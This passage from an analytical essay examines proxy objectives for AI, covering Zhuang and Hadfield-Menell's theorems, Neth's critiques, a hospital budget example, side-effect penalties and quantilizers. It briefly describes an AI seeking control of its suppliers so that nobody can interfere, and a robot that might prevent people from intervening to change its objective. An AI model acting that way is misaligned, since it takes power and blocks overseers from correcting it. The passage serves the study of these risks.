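−(E(v) − 15)² − Var(v),

where E(v) is the average and Var(v) the variance. Ordinary management can bring the average to 15, which makes the first term zero. After that, the AI can do better only by making production steadier. It may therefore want spare factories, control of its suppliers and nobody in a position to interfere. Armstrong concludes that the danger comes from pushing a quantity to an unusual value, and that this quantity can be the variance of a variable whose own value is ordinary.

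Unlike counting variables, this gives the AI a reason to affect things outside its objective. But "unusual" is a loose test, since a well-maintained factory that makes exactly 15 widgets every day also has an unusually low variance, and nobody would worry about it. The worry is that the AI can make production even steadier by taking control of everything around the factory.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

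Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn the idea of an incomplete objective into a mathematical model. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, and a person's true utility depends on all of them. A robot maximises a proxy, a stand-in for true utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The model has four main assumptions:

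- True utility is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of each is always better.
- A continuous cost function is also strictly increasing in every attribute, and a state is feasible only if its cost is at most zero.
- Each attribute has a lower limit.
- The robot moves gradually through feasible states, and eventually brings the proxy to its highest feasible value or raises it without limit.

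In one example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system maximizes a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the attributes start at 3, 3, 5 and 5, for a utility of 16. The system can raise the first two to 5 without lowering the others, which brings utility to 20, the highest possible. Raising revenue and engagement further requires lowering diversity and well-being. The system ends with about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a utility of about 14.

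Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem covers any proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in its own attributes. If the state settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lower limit. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly to make room to raise one in the proxy, so the state wouldn't have settled. They note that this final state isn't necessarily bad.

The second theorem gives the condition under which optimising such a proxy is bad. For any level of utility u, consider the set of states that the cost function allows and that have utility of at least u. Provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any such proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower, however low u is, exactly when this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u. When the set is compact, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that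 the cost function rules out or that has utility below u. Diminishing returns can produce this situation, because each further gain in a proxy attribute adds less utility while the sacrifices continue.

The philosopher Sven Neth gives a simpler example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. True utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and a state is feasible if neither is negative and 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Utility is highest when x and y are both about 3.32. A robot that maximises only happiness ends at about (4.25, 0), where utility is about 4.25. This lowers utility if the robot started at (3, 3) but raises it if the robot started at (2, 2).

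So the harm depends on how low beauty can go, as Neth points out. If it could fall to −100, the robot would end at about (4.32, −100), giving up 100 units of beauty for an extra 0.07 units of happiness, and utility would be about −96. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) claims more generally that optimisation trades arbitrarily large losses in omitted features for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. This happens in Neth's example only if beauty has no lower limit. It can't happen in the recommendation example, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say their second theorem covers that example. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would leave less room for the other features.

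Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. We could squeeze the utilities in his example into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order. The robot would still end in the same bad state, but the second theorem would no longer apply. He suggests looking at the best feasible states instead. If each of these states has at least one omitted attribute above its lower limit, the first theorem implies that the robot can't end in any of them.

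### Combinations that can't occur

Suppose a hospital can spend at most £10 million a year, with £*a* million going to staff and £*b* million to equipment, neither of which can be negative. True utility is *ab*, because the hospital needs both staff and equipment to treat patients. An AI that maximises staff spending chooses (10, 0), which has a utility of 0, while (5, 5) has a utility of 25. The first theorem applies here, but the second doesn't, because *ab* isn't strictly increasing when one of the amounts is zero.

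The feasible states fill a triangle, half of the square of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 10. If separate donors would pay up to £10 million for each purpose, the whole square would be feasible. Maximising a would then not require lowering b, because cutting equipment would no longer free money for staff. The AI could choose (10, 10), with a utility of 100, but it would have no reason to prefer this to (10, 0). The argument that a robot will sacrifice omitted attributes therefore relies on the feasible set being only part of a product.

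Critics of the model have objected that it leaves out efficiency gains. Someone who has been sleeping on the floor for no good reason can move back to her bed and be better off in every way. The objection slightly overstates the problem, because the model does allow a hospital that spends 2 on each purpose to move to 5 on each. But it doesn't allow an increase in one attribute to make more of another possible. If the hospital can hire only as many staff as its equipment can support, so that a is at most 2b, an AI that maximises a will buy equipment too. It chooses about (6.7, 3.3), with a utility of 22, so little harm results even though the proxy still omits b.

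A related objection is that many things people value go together in all easily reached states. It may take a very capable AI to get more of one without more of the others, so an incomplete objective that is safe for a weak system could be dangerous for a strong one.

### The same budget in other variables

We can also describe the hospital's budget by its total, s = a + b, and its difference, r = a − b. Spending on staff is then (s + r)/2, so the proxy omits neither variable, but the AI still chooses a = 10 and b = 0.

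In a third description, we keep a and replace b with f, the share of the remaining money spent on equipment. If staff cost 6 and equipment 3, then f is 3/4. Any a below 10 can be combined with any f from 0 to 1, so these states do form a full product.

| Variables | Proxy | Variables the proxy uses | Omitted variable as a approaches 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | one of two | b falls to 0 |
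| s and r | (s + r)/2 | both | none |
| a and f | a | one of two | f can stay at any value |

In the third description, the hospital could keep f at 1, always spending all its remaining money on equipment, and still end up with no equipment. Utility would then fall to zero even if no omitted variable changed.

Omitting a variable doesn't guarantee harm either. Let w = ab. Together, w and r determine both amounts, so they also describe the budget completely. An objective that omits r and maximises w still leads to (5, 5), because w is the true utility.

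Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could fairly reply that r is not an attribute in their sense, because their model requires true utility to increase with every attribute and people don't always want more of r. But then the list already reflects what people want, so we can't learn about the world apart from their preferences by counting omitted attributes.

Even an objective that includes everything on the right list can fail. The proxy a + b/100 increases with both staff and equipment, but it also selects (10, 0). *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but may weigh them wrongly. Maximising such a proxy leads to the frontier, where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. The paper proves that, if the feasible attributes are bounded, some proxy of this kind brings true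 utility down to a given level exactly when some state on the frontier has true utility at or below that level. In its example, an AI that values both the number of meals a restaurant serves and its customers' satisfaction may sacrifice satisfaction completely.

Such a proxy can lead to the worst state of all only if no other state has more of every attribute or less of every attribute. Cross and colleagues consider this possible but not very natural. So a complete list of attributes provides some protection, but how much depends on the shape of the feasible set.

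### The problem without variables

We can describe what goes wrong at the hospital without choosing variables. However we encode the feasible states, the proxy ranks them differently from true utility, and the ones it ranks highest are bad.

In another of Neth's examples, x and y are non-negative and sum to at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The proxy wrongly ranks (0, 2) above (4, 1), but the state it ranks highest, (0, 5), is also the best one. If a robot always reaches that state, the proxy's errors about other states do no harm.

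A good match in most states is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe. Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that controls two railway switches. It agrees with people about the value of three of the four settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. They prove that if people consider no state perfect, an error about a single state can make an AI choose the worst one. They emphasise that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

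Correlation with true utility doesn't make a measure safe to maximise either. If every feasible budget is equally likely, spending on staff has a correlation of about 0.37 with the hospital's true utility, but maximising that spending reduces the utility to zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the same point, but adds that whether harm occurs depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

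*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a geometric version of the problem. It represents an agent's long-run behaviour by the share of time the agent spends in each state, so each feasible behaviour is a point in a region. Maximising average reward selects the corner of this region that is farthest in the direction set by the reward. A proxy that gives even a small reward for something useful only as a means can change the direction enough to select another corner, where the agent pursues the means forever. Counting missing variables would not reveal this problem, because the proxy rewards too much.

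Russell's conclusion that people may get what they asked for and not what they wanted still holds when we describe the same states with different variables, but his "k of n" and his claim that the omitted variables become extreme do not, because both depend on the list. His warning is still useful to a designer whose list contains things that people care about and that compete for the same resources.

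### Holding attributes fixed or changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first requires the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, and uses the true utility of the states it can still reach as the proxy. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, whatever variables we use. But the designers have to know the true utility of those states, and the robot has to hold constant a list of attributes that may be long and unknown, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit.

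If the designers know only that more staff is usually good, the outcome depends heavily on what the AI holds fixed. Suppose the hospital starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. If the AI maximises a while holding b fixed, it moves to (8, 2), and utility rises to 16. If it holds the total fixed instead, it moves to (4, 0), and utility falls to 0.

The second remedy is for people to watch the robot and regularly change its proxy or switch it off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a robot could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot doesn't waste resources. They recommend a proxy based on the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a small increase in an attribute divided by the resources that increase uses. They prove that improving this proxy also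 improves true utility, as long as the robot stays close enough to its starting point.

At (2, 8), for example, another million pounds for staff adds 8 to the hospital's utility, while another million for equipment adds 2. The designers should therefore tell the AI to increase spending on staff. They should stop it at (5, 5), where the two sensitivities are equal. Otherwise it will continue to (10, 0).

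Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the remedies. At each step, the proxy covers the most and least sensitive attributes while the robot holds the rest fixed. They prove that this leads to the best feasible state.

Sensitivity depends on the list of variables. If the variables are the total s and the difference r, we can't calculate sensitivity for r, because changing the difference while keeping the total fixed uses no resources. But people can follow the basic advice without a list, by checking how good the state is and changing the objective before the state gets worse. This works only if they notice the change in time and the robot doesn't prevent them from intervening.

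### Penalties for side effects

Another approach is to penalise an AI for each feature of the world that it changes. Suppose a robot has to paint a blue object green, and the object is stamped with a 0. If the features are colour and mark, repainting the object changes one feature, while repainting and restamping it changes two. If the features are colour and match (whether the mark matches the colour), repainting alone changes two features, while doing both changes only one. The same penalty therefore favours leaving the mark alone under the first list and changing it under the second.

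Counting more features doesn't help. If we count colour, mark and match, every change to the object alters exactly two of them. If we counted every variable that could be defined on a set of states, all changes would be equally large, because relabelling the states can turn any change into any other. A penalty that counts features therefore needs a selective list, such as the features people care about.

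Researchers in the late 2010s tried to avoid such lists. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe it, a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein compares the probabilities of states of the world with what they would have been if the AI had not existed. Some ways of comparing probabilities give the same result under any recoding. But if the states are complete physical descriptions, nearly every action leads to a different state, even one that only moves some air. The designers then have to say which differences to ignore, so they still have to choose variables.

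Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues used in a 2018 paper, penalises an AI for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Suppose a robot has a blue object marked 0, with one tool for repainting it and another for restamping it, so that four states are possible. If the robot breaks the restamping tool, it can no longer reach the two states with a mark of 1. It has lost half of the states, whatever variables we use to describe them. But the penalty depends on which states the model distinguishes. If the model distinguishes a hundred slightly different ways of printing a 1, the robot has lost 99 per cent of the states.

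Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in how well an AI could achieve a set of other goals. Once the goals are chosen, recoding the state doesn't change the penalty. But if designers take one goal from each variable on a list, the penalty depends on that list. Suppose a robot has a blue object marked 0 and breaks the restamping tool. If the other goals are a green object and an object marked 1, the robot can no longer achieve the second. If they are a green object and a grue one, it can still achieve both, because repainting the object green also makes it grue.

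### Limiting optimisation

Some papers from 2025 and 2026 describe the danger in terms of how hard an AI optimises, without listing features. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) considers a goal, a proxy and the difference between them. It calls the Goodhart effect strong if the goal's expected value falls as we look only at higher and higher values of the proxy.

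*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures how many bits of information a proxy carries about the true reward. It argues that unless this number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the expected proxy reward will cause a catastrophe. It also proves that for any number of bits, there is a proxy that leads to an outcome better than the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

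Cross and colleagues suggest building AI systems that don't maximise, such as quantilizers, which choose from a top share of the available actions. Suppose a quantilizer ranks the hospital's feasible budgets by spending on staff and picks one at random from the top share, with all points of the triangle equally likely.

| Budgets it picks from | Average true utility |
|---|---|
| all | 8.3 |
| top 44 per cent | 11.1 |
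| top 10 per cent | 8.0 |
| top 1 per cent | 3.1 |
| only the highest | 0 |

Mild optimisation of this proxy helps, but strong optimisation does harm. The quantilizer doesn't require the information that people care about equipment, but it does require a probability for each budget, and what it means for all budgets to be equally likely depends on the variables. If f is the share of the remaining money spent on equipment, and we instead spread a evenly from 0 to 10 and f evenly from 0 to 1, the top 10 per cent of budgets have an average utility of only 2.3.
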